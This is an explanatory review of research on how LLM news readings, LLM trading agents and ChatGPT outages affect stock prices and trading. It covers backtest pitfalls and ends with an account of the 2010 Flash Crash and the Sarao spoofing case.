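Lopez-Lira and Tang told GPT-4 to act as a financial expert and asked whether each headline was good or bad for the company's stock price in the short term. The model had to answer YES, NO or UNKNOWN and add a one-sentence explanation. They converted the answers to 1, −1 and 0. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. The headlines ran from October 2021 to May 2024 and covered 4,123 US companies, with about 159,000 pairings of a headline with a company and date.

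Most of the headlines appeared outside trading hours. For these, a simulated portfolio bought the stocks with positive scores when the market opened and sold short those with negative scores (borrowed and sold them, to profit if they fell). It divided money equally among the stocks it bought and equally among those it shorted, then closed every position at the end of the day.

Between the previous close and the opening, prices moved the way GPT-4's scores implied on 93.3% of days. Nobody could have earned the return from those moves, because they were over before the portfolio could buy. After the opening, the portfolio made money on 58% of days and earned an average of 0.34% a day before costs. Its annualized Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a safe interest rate divided by how much returns vary, was 2.97. But the strategy replaced nearly all its holdings every day, and a cost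 of 0.2% to buy and then sell a holding made it unprofitable. Its profits were also largest in small stocks and after bad news, where trading costs tend to be highest.

The question in the prompt is about the stock price rather than the company's income, so a YES is partly a prediction of how other traders will react. That prediction can come true because those traders put the same question to the same model.

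### Asking for a forecast instead

A sentiment score describes a text. Traders usually turn it into a forecast by estimating how past scores related to past returns. The forecast names an outcome, a date and a size, so anyone can check it later. In Lopez-Lira and Tang's data for overnight news, each extra point in GPT-4's score was associated with an extra 0.16% of return after the opening. At that rate, System A's score of +0.6 would have justified a forecast of about 100.10 for Halden, not 102.

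The other option is to ask the model for the forecast. Bybee (2023), in *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations*, gave GPT-3.5 a sample of *Wall Street Journal* headlines from 1984 to 2021, 300 for each month. Bybee asked the model whether each headline's news would raise or lower the S&P 500, by how much on a scale from 0 to 1, and with what confidence. Bybee then calculated a balance, which is the number of "increase" answers minus the number of "decrease" answers, divided by their total. Over the whole sample, 15% of answers were "increase", 27% were "decrease" and the rest were "uncertain", which gives a balance of about −0.28.

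This balance rose and fell with surveys of private investors and chief financial officers. Like the surveys, it was higher after the market had risen, and high readings tended to come before poor returns. GPT-3.5 was given one headline at a time and no price data, so unless it recalled the period from its training, past returns could affect its forecasts only through the way journalists wrote after a rise. Removing prices from an AI system's inputs therefore doesn't stop prices from influencing its beliefs.

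Some prompts call for a range. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024) requested next month's expected return and a low and a high figure, with a one-in-ten chance that the return would fall below the low figure. Unlike a bare YES, a range like this can help a trader decide how much to buy.

In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model predicted a particular chief financial officer's survey answers reasonably well from a company profile and that person's earlier answers. But a model can accurately predict what someone expects and still be wrong about what happens, so anyone who trades on an LLM's forecast needs to know whether they asked for a person's expectation or for the outcome itself.

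### One headline through a trading agent

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes a trading agent built around an LLM. Every five trading days, a program assembles a prompt with recent news, prices and the agent's holdings, and the LLM replies with a list of orders. The table follows the second Halden headline, "Halden shares climb on dividend hopes", through a similar agent that also makes an explicit forecast. System A already owns Halden shares.

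| Step | What happens | What can re-enter from earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | A program picks up to three Halden headlines from the last 72 hours | The story about a rise that A's buying started |
| Reading | The score goes from +0.6 to +0.8 | Lessons A stored after its first purchase |
| Forecast | The LLM weighs the score with recent returns and trading volume, and expects 103 | The half-per-cent rise and the volume from A's own order |
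| Position size | The LLM raises Halden's share of the portfolio | A's present holding and the paper gain on it |
| Risk check | Ordinary code cuts any order above a fixed limit | The paper gain again, if the limit is a percentage of the portfolio's value |
| Order | The purchase uses up more sell offers | The new price, which the next prompt will contain |

Wang's program marks a story as confirmed if it appears in an official filing, in a company release or at two independent news outlets. This is a sensible defence against false reports. However, if System A's own purchase pushed up Halden's shares, two outlets could independently and accurately report the rise, and the program would mark the story as confirmed.

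The benchmark also charges agents for price impact, using the square-root rule. If a stock typically moves 2% a day and the order is 1% of its daily volume (the largest the benchmark allows), the charge is 2% times the square root of 0.01, or 0.2%. The benchmark subtracts this from the agent's returns but leaves the historical prices unchanged, so the next prompt never shows the impact of the agent's own trades.

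Wang compared prompts with orders to work out what the models responded to. All five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy a stock with a higher news score and, in most tests, one with unusually high volume. They tended to sell the stocks that had fallen furthest below their highest price of the past year. In a replay of the 2020 crash, the agents cut their stock holdings from 69% of their money at the market's peak to 14% at its low, and had raised them only to 42% by the end of June. In a live market, selling after prices fall pushes them down further. If the agents' trades were large enough, part of their reaction to news and volume would also be a reaction to their own trades.

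### How well do these forecasts predict returns now?

Wang tested six models in 91 runs over three periods: 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. The main measure was alpha, an agent's return minus what it earned from exposure to the market and to common investing styles. No run had a statistically significant alpha, but a single year is so noisy that only an alpha of about 14% would have been significant. The average alpha, which is better evidence, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

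The news score the agents followed had almost no correlation (0.004) with the ranking of stocks by return over the next five days. When Wang withheld the headlines from two of the models, their returns hardly changed.

A weak form of the effect Lopez-Lira and Tang found remains. When GPT-5.6 Luna scored the headlines itself, its scores had a correlation of 0.021 with the next day's returns, which is unlikely to be due to chance. A trading cost of 2.7 basis points on each purchase and sale would eliminate the profit. These results cover only 56 very large US companies and small to mid-sized models that traded at the next day's opening, so they don't show what the strongest models could do in small stocks or within minutes of a headline.

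Other recent tests had similar results. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) had agents trade around the time of 598 earnings announcements, and none did significantly better than the simple controls. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 accounts in which LLM agents traded their users' cryptocurrency for 21 days. As a group, the agents showed no ability to predict the direction of prices, though three weeks of trading 12 memecoins is a poor guide to how they would do with shares.

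The loop can do harm even when the forecasts are poor. An agent that buys on positive headlines pushes the price up whether or not the headlines predict anything, and if they don't, the rise has to reverse later. After pessimistic editions of the newspaper column that Tetlock studied, prices fell and then recovered.

### Why the reported profits were higher

Many papers report LLM agents that beat the market by wide margins. *The Alpha Illusion* (Ye, Han and colleagues, 2026; summarized by harbourfrontquant in *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*) argues that public evidence can't yet separate real skill from the effects of leaked information, omitted costs and short samples.

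Most of these results come from backtests, which replay old market data from periods an LLM may have read about in training. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna only company names and dates and asked how the shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with the true one, compared with 0.25 for windows after its training data ended. Quantpedia's *The Memorization Problem* describes a test in which GPT-4o recalled past levels of the S&P 500 with an average error of 0.01%. In the earnings study, four of 34 agent variants looked profitable before the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and all four had seen the real company names. But memory doesn't always help, since Luna's forecasts for 2022 were no better when Wang showed it the names.

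Imprecise timestamps can also leak future information into a backtest. If a headline appears at 16:05 and the backtest files it under that day's date, the simulated trader can buy at the 16:00 closing price. Wang tested a simple rule that bought after good company results or outlooks and sold short after bad ones. The rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade when headlines were filed by date, but lost 6.7 when it received each headline at the minute of publication and traded at the next opening.

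Trading tests often leave out trading costs. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, checked 75 papers with a trading test and found that 51% deducted no trading costs and that the median test covered 12 months. Xia and colleagues found explicit costs in 47 of the 80 trading systems they examined. Costs affect some agents more than others because some trade far more often, and *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) shows that different cost assumptions can change which agent performs best.

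Some trading systems have reported very high results from short tests. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites TradingAgents, which had reported Sharpe ratios of 5.60 to 8.21, all from three months in which the stocks it traded were rising. Another system, FinMem, had a reported 23% gain on Microsoft shares but lost 22% in a controlled retest. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, extended such tests to two decades and more than 100 stocks, and the reported advantages shrank markedly. Chance within the model also affects returns. In Wang's runs, changing only the random seed moved the return by 5.2 percentage points on average, compared with a gap of 8.7 points between the best and worst models of 2026.

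*The Alpha Illusion* also argues that the confidence an LLM expresses in words is not a probability anyone can safely bet on, a problem that better backtests wouldn't fix. Ye and colleagues recommend using the LLM only to extract information from text, and leaving the forecast, the position size and the order to separate programs. That would make the loop easier to trace, because each program passes on a number that somebody can record. But the headline about Halden's rise would still enter the loop when the LLM extracts information from the news.

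### Do profits shrink as more traders use the same tools?

The Sharpe ratio of Lopez-Lira and Tang's strategy fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. They suggest that prices were absorbing news faster because traders were adopting LLMs, but they call the evidence suggestive. The timing fits only partly, because the largest drop was from 2021 to 2022 and ChatGPT did not launch until November 2022. The 6.54 is also very uncertain, because a Sharpe ratio measured over a single quarter has a standard error of about 2.

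Didisheim and colleagues found a similar decline over a longer period, according to *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026). The five-year Sharpe ratio of another news strategy drifted down from peaks near 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 in the years after 2018. They attribute this to asset managers' use of language models, but this inference is also based on timing, without data on which managers used which models.

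Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, put the idea into a formula for a signal's half-life, the time it takes to lose half its strength:

half-life = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

θ is the rate at which a signal fades without AI, and δ is the extra fading caused by AI traders who act on it. If θ is 0.012 a month, the signal's half-life without AI is 58 months. Meng and Chen get 18 months at present levels of AI use, which requires δ to be about 0.027, more than twice the natural rate. But they reuse the AI share of 0.70 and the signal correlation of 0.60 from their work on systemic risk. They test the model on simulated portfolios and fund returns, and nobody has observed AI shortening a signal's half-life to 18 months.

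Even a well-measured decline in profits from following a model could have two explanations. If many traders use the same model and it reads a headline correctly, the price jumps straight to the right level and leaves nothing to earn afterwards. If the model misreads the headline, the price can jump just as fast to the wrong level, and traders who arrive late lose money when the price corrects. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to check whether the first jump later reverses, as Tetlock did for the newspaper column.

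## Do machine readings of the news move prices beyond the news itself?

When a share price rises after a favourable article, traders may be responding to the article or to a machine's score of it. The two responses are hard to tell apart because an accurate score of a favourable article is also favourable. System A's purchase raised Halden's price to 100.50, but an outsider would see only a headline followed by a rise, which a few optimistic human readers could also have caused.

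Researchers have used two kinds of accident to separate the effect of a machine's reading from the effect of the news itself. In the first, software scores an article wrongly, so a trader relying on the score would react differently from one who read the article. In the second, the software stops working for an hour or two, so the news arrives as usual but without a machine's reading.

### Articles that the software misjudged

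Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2015) studied the mistakes of RavenPack, a news analytics firm, in *First to “Read” the News*. RavenPack's software scores each article on the Dow Jones Newswire in about 300 milliseconds. The firm advises clients to keep only articles with a relevance score of 90 or more, and prices did not react to articles that scored lower. Lopez-Lira and Tang later used RavenPack's relevance scores to choose headlines.

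The service went live in April 2009. RavenPack later improved how its software matches articles to companies, and it ran each new version over old articles going back to February 2004. Von Beschwitz and colleagues treated the September 2012 version as correct and compared its scores with those of the versions that traders had used at the time. They found two kinds of mistake. False alarms were articles that only the old software marked as relevant to a company, and missed articles were those that only the new software marked as relevant.

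The cleaner test compares the 7,342 articles that the old software missed between April 2009 and September 2012 with the 314,570 that both versions marked as relevant. Prices reacted faster to the marked articles, which would not have happened if traders had reacted only to the news. On average, 13.2% of the price movement in the two minutes after an article's release happened in the first five seconds, too soon for a person to have read it. A mark from the old software raised that share by 1.3 percentage points. It also raised the first five seconds' share of trading volume, which averaged 5.8%, by 0.5 points.

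To check whether the marked articles were simply more important, the researchers ran a placebo test, which repeats a comparison where the supposed cause can't have been at work. They used articles from February 2004 to March 2009. RavenPack added the old software's marks for those years later, so no trader could have acted on them at the time. If marked articles were more important, prices should have reacted faster to them in those years too, but there was no significant difference, and the gap opened around the time the service went live.

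The stock also became more expensive to trade in the first five seconds after a marked article. A market maker who has not yet read the article risks selling to someone whose computer has already scored it, so it makes sense to widen the spread.

### Did false alarms push prices the wrong way?

If traders act on a false alarm, the price should jump and then fall back. The researchers found this pattern in average prices after false alarms. For about 30 seconds, the price moved much as it did after relevant news. It then reversed, and most of the move was gone after two minutes. They attribute this to fast programs trading on the score and people correcting the price once they have read the article.

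Their statistical test is less clear. It compares false alarms after the launch with pre-launch articles that the old software would have marked wrongly. The table shows how many basis points prices moved in the direction of the sentiment score, in the version of the test with the most controls.

| Period | First 5 seconds | Rest of the two minutes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 0.10 | 1.54 | 1.64 |
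| After launch | 0.66 | 0.88 | 1.54 |

The extra 0.56 basis points in the first five seconds is statistically significant, but the later drop of 0.66 could be due to chance. Von Beschwitz and colleagues interpret the two changes as an overreaction and its reversal. However, the total price movement is almost the same before and after the launch, so the articles may have contained some real news, and the software may only have made prices react sooner. The articles certainly had some relevance, because before the launch they were followed by about three-quarters as much extra price movement as correctly marked articles. The evidence for a real distortion is therefore mostly the plotted averages.

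Whichever explanation is right, the effect is tiny. On a $100 share, 0.56 basis points is about half a cent. Journalists wouldn't report a move that small, and if it disappears within two minutes, slower systems have little time to detect it.

These sizes come from the 2015 draft, which compared the false alarms to miniature flash crashes (rapid price falls that largely reverse within minutes or hours). The 2018 version, as quoted in CAIA's *Inaccurate News Analytics*, called the market "quite resilient" to such errors. In the published version, von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2020) describe the distortions as small and quickly corrected, but still report faster reactions and lower liquidity. The effects were largest for press releases, where the software was good at filtering out a company's positive spin.

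The study covers only one vendor, RavenPack. If other traders used different software to read the same articles, the study would understate the effect of machine reading as a whole.

### Trusting scores that have recently worked

Traders also relied more on RavenPack's scores in industries where the scores had recently been right, either because their programs adjusted themselves or because people adjusted them. For each industry, von Beschwitz and colleagues looked at articles from the previous six months and measured how far prices had moved in the direction of the score within two minutes of publication. Where this measure was one standard deviation higher, a mark's effect on the five-second return was 57 to 100% larger.

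Judging scores by later returns could become circular, because traders' own orders can make a score look right. This effect was probably weak here. Two minutes after the news, prices had moved about as far for articles the system missed as for the ones it marked, so little of the push from traders' orders remained. A firm that judged its scores by five-second returns would have a much bigger problem.

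### When ChatGPT stopped working

RavenPack's mistakes date from years before anybody traded on LLMs. To study how LLMs affect trading, researchers use outages. *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examined eight ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours, and found that US share trading fell significantly when ChatGPT went down.

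Two articles from the researchers' university, Singapore Management University, give different figures for the fall in trading volume. Chong puts it at roughly 10% of average volume in *Generative AI and the stock market*, while Lee puts it at roughly 6% in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*. Even 6% is a lot of trading to attribute to a chatbot that was less than a year old, and eight outages is a small sample.

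Some details do fit the explanation. Volume fell more for companies with news just before or during the outage, and for those whose institutional owners trade often. Chong adds that the decline appeared only about 30 minutes into an outage. The delay suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to work through information rather than to place automated orders, which would have stopped at once.

Price impact and the variance of returns also fell during the outages, which Cheng, Lin and Zhao take as a sign that fewer informed traders were active. They also found that AI-assisted trading made prices more informative in the long run, meaning that prices better reflected the state of the company. For this finding, according to their 2024 draft, they inferred which stocks ChatGPT users traded most from how much each stock's volume fell in the outages. The long-run result is weaker than the one on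 volume because it compares different companies, and those that attract ChatGPT users may have more informative prices for other reasons.

WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes a study of which investors trade in line with AI sentiment scores. Retail investors, private individuals trading their own money, began matching the scores almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, and the match declined during outages. Short sellers had matched the scores for years before ChatGPT existed. The researchers attribute this to earlier machine-learning tools, but a skilled person reading the same articles would also tend to agree with a good score. The decline during outages is therefore better evidence of AI use than the match alone.

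### Do retail investors with the same chatbot make the same trades?

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) looks at retail investors in more detail, using 21 ChatGPT outages from 2023 and 2024 and 2,340 US stocks. It compares each five-minute interval during an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Retail volume was 5.6% lower during the outages, and there were 6.3% fewer retail trades.

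Stocks also moved together less during outages. The strongest common pattern in five-minute returns accounted for 11.4% of the variation across the market, compared with 17.0% in normal times. Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike, and calls the result "GenAI-induced herding". Unlike investors who herd in the usual sense, these investors need not follow or even see one another, because they get similar answers from the same model.

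A second piece of evidence for this is harder to interpret. Three measures of disagreement among investors rose during the outages, but all three use unusually heavy trading as a sign of disagreement. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that trading falls when ChatGPT is down. Both results can be right, because the measures adjust for normal or market-wide trading, but heavy trading in a stock can have many causes other than disagreement.

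Similar trades are harmless, or even useful, if the shared belief is correct. To test whether it was, Xiaoxue He checked whether prices later reversed, as Tetlock had done for the newspaper column. When ChatGPT was available, prices fell further for about 15 minutes after heavy retail selling, then recovered over the next few days, which looks like overreaction. The pattern disappeared during ChatGPT outages, although most of the differences are significant only at the 10% level. The pattern was also weaker for companies with a lot of recent news, perhaps because ChatGPT's answers vary more when it has more news to draw on.

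The results for buying show the opposite. When ChatGPT was available, retail buying was followed by higher prices that mostly lasted. When retail investors bought during outages, the price tended to be lower three days later. That three-day difference is statistically stronger than the main results for selling. By the same test, then, ChatGPT seems to have improved retail buying while making retail selling worse, so the conclusion that it causes overreaction fits only the selling results.

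This research had no data on what investors asked ChatGPT, so it could not link their questions to trades. The sample also leaves out stocks that retail investors rarely trade.

### One set of facts, two explanations

When ChatGPT is down, trading costs less and prices are less volatile. Xiaoxue He found that price impact fell by 15%, the spread traders actually paid by 4.4% and volatility by 9.0%. Cheng, Lin and Zhao also found that price impact and variance fell, and their 2024 draft reports narrower spreads as well.

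They explain these changes in opposite ways, though a narrower spread fits both explanations. Cheng, Lin and Zhao argue that some informed traders lost a tool, so market makers had less to fear from them. Xiaoxue He argues that investors' beliefs became less alike. Retail investors often buy what has fallen and sell what has risen, which supplies liquidity to everyone else, and they did this more during the outages.

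Other evidence supports the first account. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* reports that the variance ratio, which compares how much a price varies over long intervals with how much it varies over short ones, rose during ChatGPT outages. The ratio rises when price moves tend to continue, a sign that news is entering the price slowly. *Generative AI and Asset Management* reports that prices became more efficient as hedge funds adopted generative AI, and that the funds that adopted it earned 2 to 4% a year more than those that did not.

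Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that spreads widened when Italy banned ChatGPT, whereas they narrowed during the American outages. Analysts based in Italy also issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. An outage takes away an investor's tool for an hour or two, but a ban also reduces the analysis available to everyone, so market makers may know less about what a share is worth.

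Both accounts could be right at different times. In the model in *Limits to Adoption*, LLMs add both information and correlated errors (mistakes that many traders make in the same direction at once) to trading, so efficiency first rises with adoption and then falls. In the data, the gains for companies more exposed to ChatGPT peaked in mid-October 2023, about 10.5 months after its launch. All eight outages that Cheng, Lin and Zhao studied came before that date, while Xiaoxue He's sample runs to the end of 2024.

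Qiang Cheng gave a similar warning in an interview with Lee, saying that the gain in efficiency depended on relatively few people using ChatGPT to trade, and that if nearly everyone relied on one tool there would be "one voice in the market". But a simpler cause of the peak could be that rival chatbots were spreading in 2023 and 2024, so a measure based on ChatGPT outages would have captured less and less of investors' total AI use.

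The studies also cover different investors. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found larger effects among institutions, while Xiaoxue He studied only retail trades. ChatGPT could easily help a fund that has its own analysts while also misleading some of the people who ask it whether to sell.

### Can investors switch to another model?

Investors who lose access to ChatGPT during an outage can switch to Claude or Gemini. If many do, the change in trading during the outage understates how much trading depends on LLMs in general, though it may still be a fair measure of how much trading depends on ChatGPT.

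*Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a 2026 study by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that can separate the effect of machine readings from the effect of the news itself. The study covers outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025, and treats severe outages at one provider separately from outages at several at once. If investors switch to another provider when theirs fails, only the simultaneous outages should have much effect.

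The study looks at companies with news on the day of an LLM outage that lasted past the market's close, and compares each stock's return with that of a portfolio of similar stocks. It measures the tone of the news with RavenPack's scores, which don't depend on the LLMs that failed. The design's weakness is that it uses daily returns, which would not show a half-hour delay in the reaction to a morning headline.

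### When the models disagree

Investors who use different models may get different answers to the same question. In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) gave models from six providers headlines from 2023 and 2024 about US companies. Each model classified the news as good or bad for the share price over the next day, week and month, and scored it from 0 to 100.

The models' answers varied a good deal. When the cinema chain AMC sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture, four models rated the news good for the next day and two rated it bad. For the month ahead, the two that had rated it bad switched to good, one of the other four switched to bad, and the remaining three returned "unknown".

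Each standard deviation increase in the models' average score went with a 0.13% higher return the next day. When the models' scores were one standard deviation further apart, the stock's trading volume was 4.64% higher the next day, and its return was 0.12% lower over the rest of the week. The usual explanation for the lower return is that selling short is costly or forbidden, so people who think a share is overpriced can't easily act on that view unless they already own some. Optimists therefore set the price at first, and it falls later.

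But a headline that divides six models probably divides human readers too, and their disagreement could lower later returns even if no one traded on the models' readings. Cheng, Hu and Li address this by looking at ChatGPT outages, when the link between disagreement and returns was 67% weaker. The outages should not have weakened the link if ambiguous news were the whole explanation, so this is good evidence that some of the disagreement reaches the market through the models.

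It is uncertain how much machine readings move prices beyond the news itself. The researchers questioned the models directly, so they know what each model would have told an investor but not whether any investor asked. The six providers' answers are also not all independent, because Microsoft's Copilot runs on OpenAI's models.

These results are compatible with Xiaoxue He's. ChatGPT had about 60% of the US chatbot market in 2025, so a large group of investors can share one view of a headline while smaller groups using other models hold different views. The price then depends on which group trades more and who can sell.

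### How much of the loop has anyone observed?

The experiments all cover the half of the loop that runs from a machine's reading of the news to orders and prices. The table shows which steps each experiment can identify.

| Study | What changed by accident | What responded | What nobody could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Beschwitz and colleagues | RavenPack's mark on an article | Price, volume and liquidity within seconds | Whether the new price affected later scores |
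| Cheng, Lin and Zhao | Access to ChatGPT | Volume, price impact and variance | What investors asked, and what they did with the answers |
| Xiaoxue He | Access to ChatGPT | Retail trades, joint movement of stocks, later reversals | Which retail investors used ChatGPT |
| Cheng, Hu and Li | Access to ChatGPT | The link between model disagreement and later returns | Whether investors had consulted the models |

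Evidence that prices also affect beliefs comes from other studies, such as Tetlock's finding that the *Wall Street Journal* column grew gloomier after the market fell. Multiplying the effect of beliefs on prices by the effect of prices on beliefs would give the strength of the feedback only if both estimates came from the same traders, texts and time scale. The time scales here differ, since RavenPack's effect lasted for seconds and the column came out once a day.

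In *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025) come closest to tracing a full loop, from buying to AI-written posts to more trading. They used GPTZero, a program that estimates the probability that a text was written by AI, to analyze posts about US companies from June 2022 to December 2024. On WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum for speculative traders, the estimated probability of AI authorship was 44 to 55% higher after heavy retail buying of a stock. Comments with a similar tone followed the AI-written posts, and then came more trading and higher volatility over the next five days.

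These are associations, however, and a simpler explanation fits them. Excitement about a stock leads to buying, then posts of every kind, then more buying, and the AI-written posts might have had the same effect if people had written them. GPTZero also can't distinguish an opinion the AI formed from one it only reworded for someone who already held the shares.

The pattern was different on Seeking Alpha, where editors review each article before publication. Writers there used AI more when covering unfamiliar companies or when information was scarce. After a very favourable AI-written article, the stock returned about 0.35% over the next week, with no sign of a later reversal, and spreads narrowed. If AI text feeds a loop on WallStreetBets, the cause is probably what people there use it for and how little anyone checks it, more than the technology itself.

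To observe a whole loop, researchers would need to link a model's score to the orders that followed, those orders to a change in price, and the new price to the same model's next score. AI companies have the prompts and responses and brokers have the orders, but a platform that runs LLM agents for its customers has both, so its records would be the best place to look.

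## What did flash crashes and false news reports show about automated feedback?

Investigators obtained the trading records of every account in the market where one automated feedback loop, the Flash Crash, began. On 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5 to 6% in about four and a half minutes and made up the loss over roughly the next quarter of an hour. No economic or company news explains the fall. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, published a joint report on it that September. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade press article, quotes the report at length.

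### A sale of 75,000 contracts

The crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract traded in Chicago that gains and loses value with the S&P 500. Each contract was worth about $55,000. An investor who owns many shares and fears a fall in prices can hedge by selling E-minis. If prices fall, the gain on the futures offsets the loss on the shares.

Investors were already nervous that day about European government debt. By 2:30 in the afternoon the Dow was down about 2.5%, and waiting orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's target was to sell 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of at least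 this size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often and rarely hold much for long, were among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they usually hold, and then began to sell as well. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall in prices to the stock market.

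| Time in New York | What happened in the E-mini |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts, and the price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders are down to $58 million, and the exchange's automatic safeguard pauses trading for five seconds |
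| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:51 | The program finishes its sale |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to its level before the drop |

A separate crisis in individual shares began at about 2:45 and was mostly over by 3:00. Many firms' trading systems had stopped automatically when prices moved too far, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. Some suspected bad data. Others told the investigators that, because so many prices were falling at once, they feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet, though none had happened.

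With so few buyers left, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled those trades. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, for example, went from $39.98 to one cent and back to $39.51 within four minutes (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*).

### A loop that ran through volume

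*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010) summarizes the official account as a loop in which the program's selling raised trading volume and the higher volume made the program sell faster. The 9% rule makes sense if heavy trading means plenty of people want to buy. But when high-frequency traders pass the same contracts back and forth, volume rises without anyone new wanting to keep them.

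The strength of such a loop depends on how often the contracts the program sells change hands. In a simplified example, other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute and the program sells 9% of the latest volume, starting with 900. If the buyers keep those contracts, volume rises to 10,900, the program then sells 981, and volume settles at about 10,990. The feedback strength is only 0.09, so the loop hardly matters. If each contract the program sells changes hands five times, the feedback strength is 0.45 and volume settles at about 18,200. Volume would grow without limit only if each contract changed hands more than 11 times.

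Nobody can work out the true number from the totals, because contracts from other sellers were also being traded. At 2:45, the fast traders traded many more contracts than they kept, but this burst lasted only 14 seconds.

The program in this loop did not forecast the S&P 500 or adjust its pace of selling to the price. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, then sold the remaining 40,000 more than twice as fast, in less than six minutes, while the price was recovering. Prices rose despite the faster selling because buyers had returned. The volume loop set the speed of the selling, but that speed caused a crash only when buyers were scarce.

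### Did the fast traders make it worse?

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it, from more than 15,000 accounts. Among the accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little, it calls the 16 most active High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. Investors building up lasting positions sold about 80,000 contracts and bought only about 50,000, leaving a gap of about 30,000 that these two groups would have had to fill. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts.

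Kirilenko and colleagues measured how traders' holdings moved with the price from second to second. Their main finding is that the High Frequency Traders' pattern was much the same during the fall as on the calm days, while the Market Makers' pattern changed. So the fastest programs kept trading in their usual way and did not malfunction.

This doesn't clear High Frequency Traders of blame. On ordinary days, they did about a third of the selling to waiting buyers, but 55% of it just before the best bid dropped. They were quick to sell to the last buyers at a given price before it dropped. This moves the price by a tick when plenty of other buyers are waiting, but it can deepen a fall when there are hardly any. In an earlier draft, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) had concluded that the fast traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse.

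### Fake orders in the order book

In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader in London, at the request of the US authorities. He was accused of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders about supply or demand. According to CFTC (2015), Sarao had adapted an ordinary trading program to place four to six very large sell orders just above the market price. The program moved the orders as the price changed, so that they stayed visible but were unlikely to be filled. On 6 May 2010 it ran for more than two hours before the crash, with close to $200 million of these orders.

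Many trading programs read the order book, so fake orders could have misled a large number of them at once. CFTC (2016) reports that Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and admitted manipulating the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, including 6 May. He then helped the government identify other cheats, and in January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

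The guilty plea doesn't show that Sarao caused the crash. Even the CFTC alleged only that his fake orders contributed to the conditions that led to it. Aldrich and colleagues rebuilt the order book to the millisecond and found little or no relationship between imbalances that far from the current price and later price changes. They think it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash, though they can't rule out that some program was monitoring for this kind of imbalance and withdrew because of it.

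Aldrich and colleagues also found a possible cause that had gone unnoticed. At about the time the crash began, trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 started reaching the public data feed later and later. Once the delay passed 90 seconds, the feed started to label those trades as late, and the recovery began immediately. Traders may have pulled out because they couldn't trust the data, or the delay may just have been a symptom of frantic trading. Aldrich and colleagues call this finding preliminary, and the official report had already concluded that data delays were not the main cause. But the finding makes it harder to credit the recovery to the five-second pause, as people usually do, because the pause came just before the labels changed.

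### Was one seller to blame?

CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, objected to the focus on one seller. The seller's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume, and it accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. Waddell & Reed made a similar argument in its own defense in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. It said that it was one of about 250 firms trading E-minis during the sell-off and that the price had risen during its trade.

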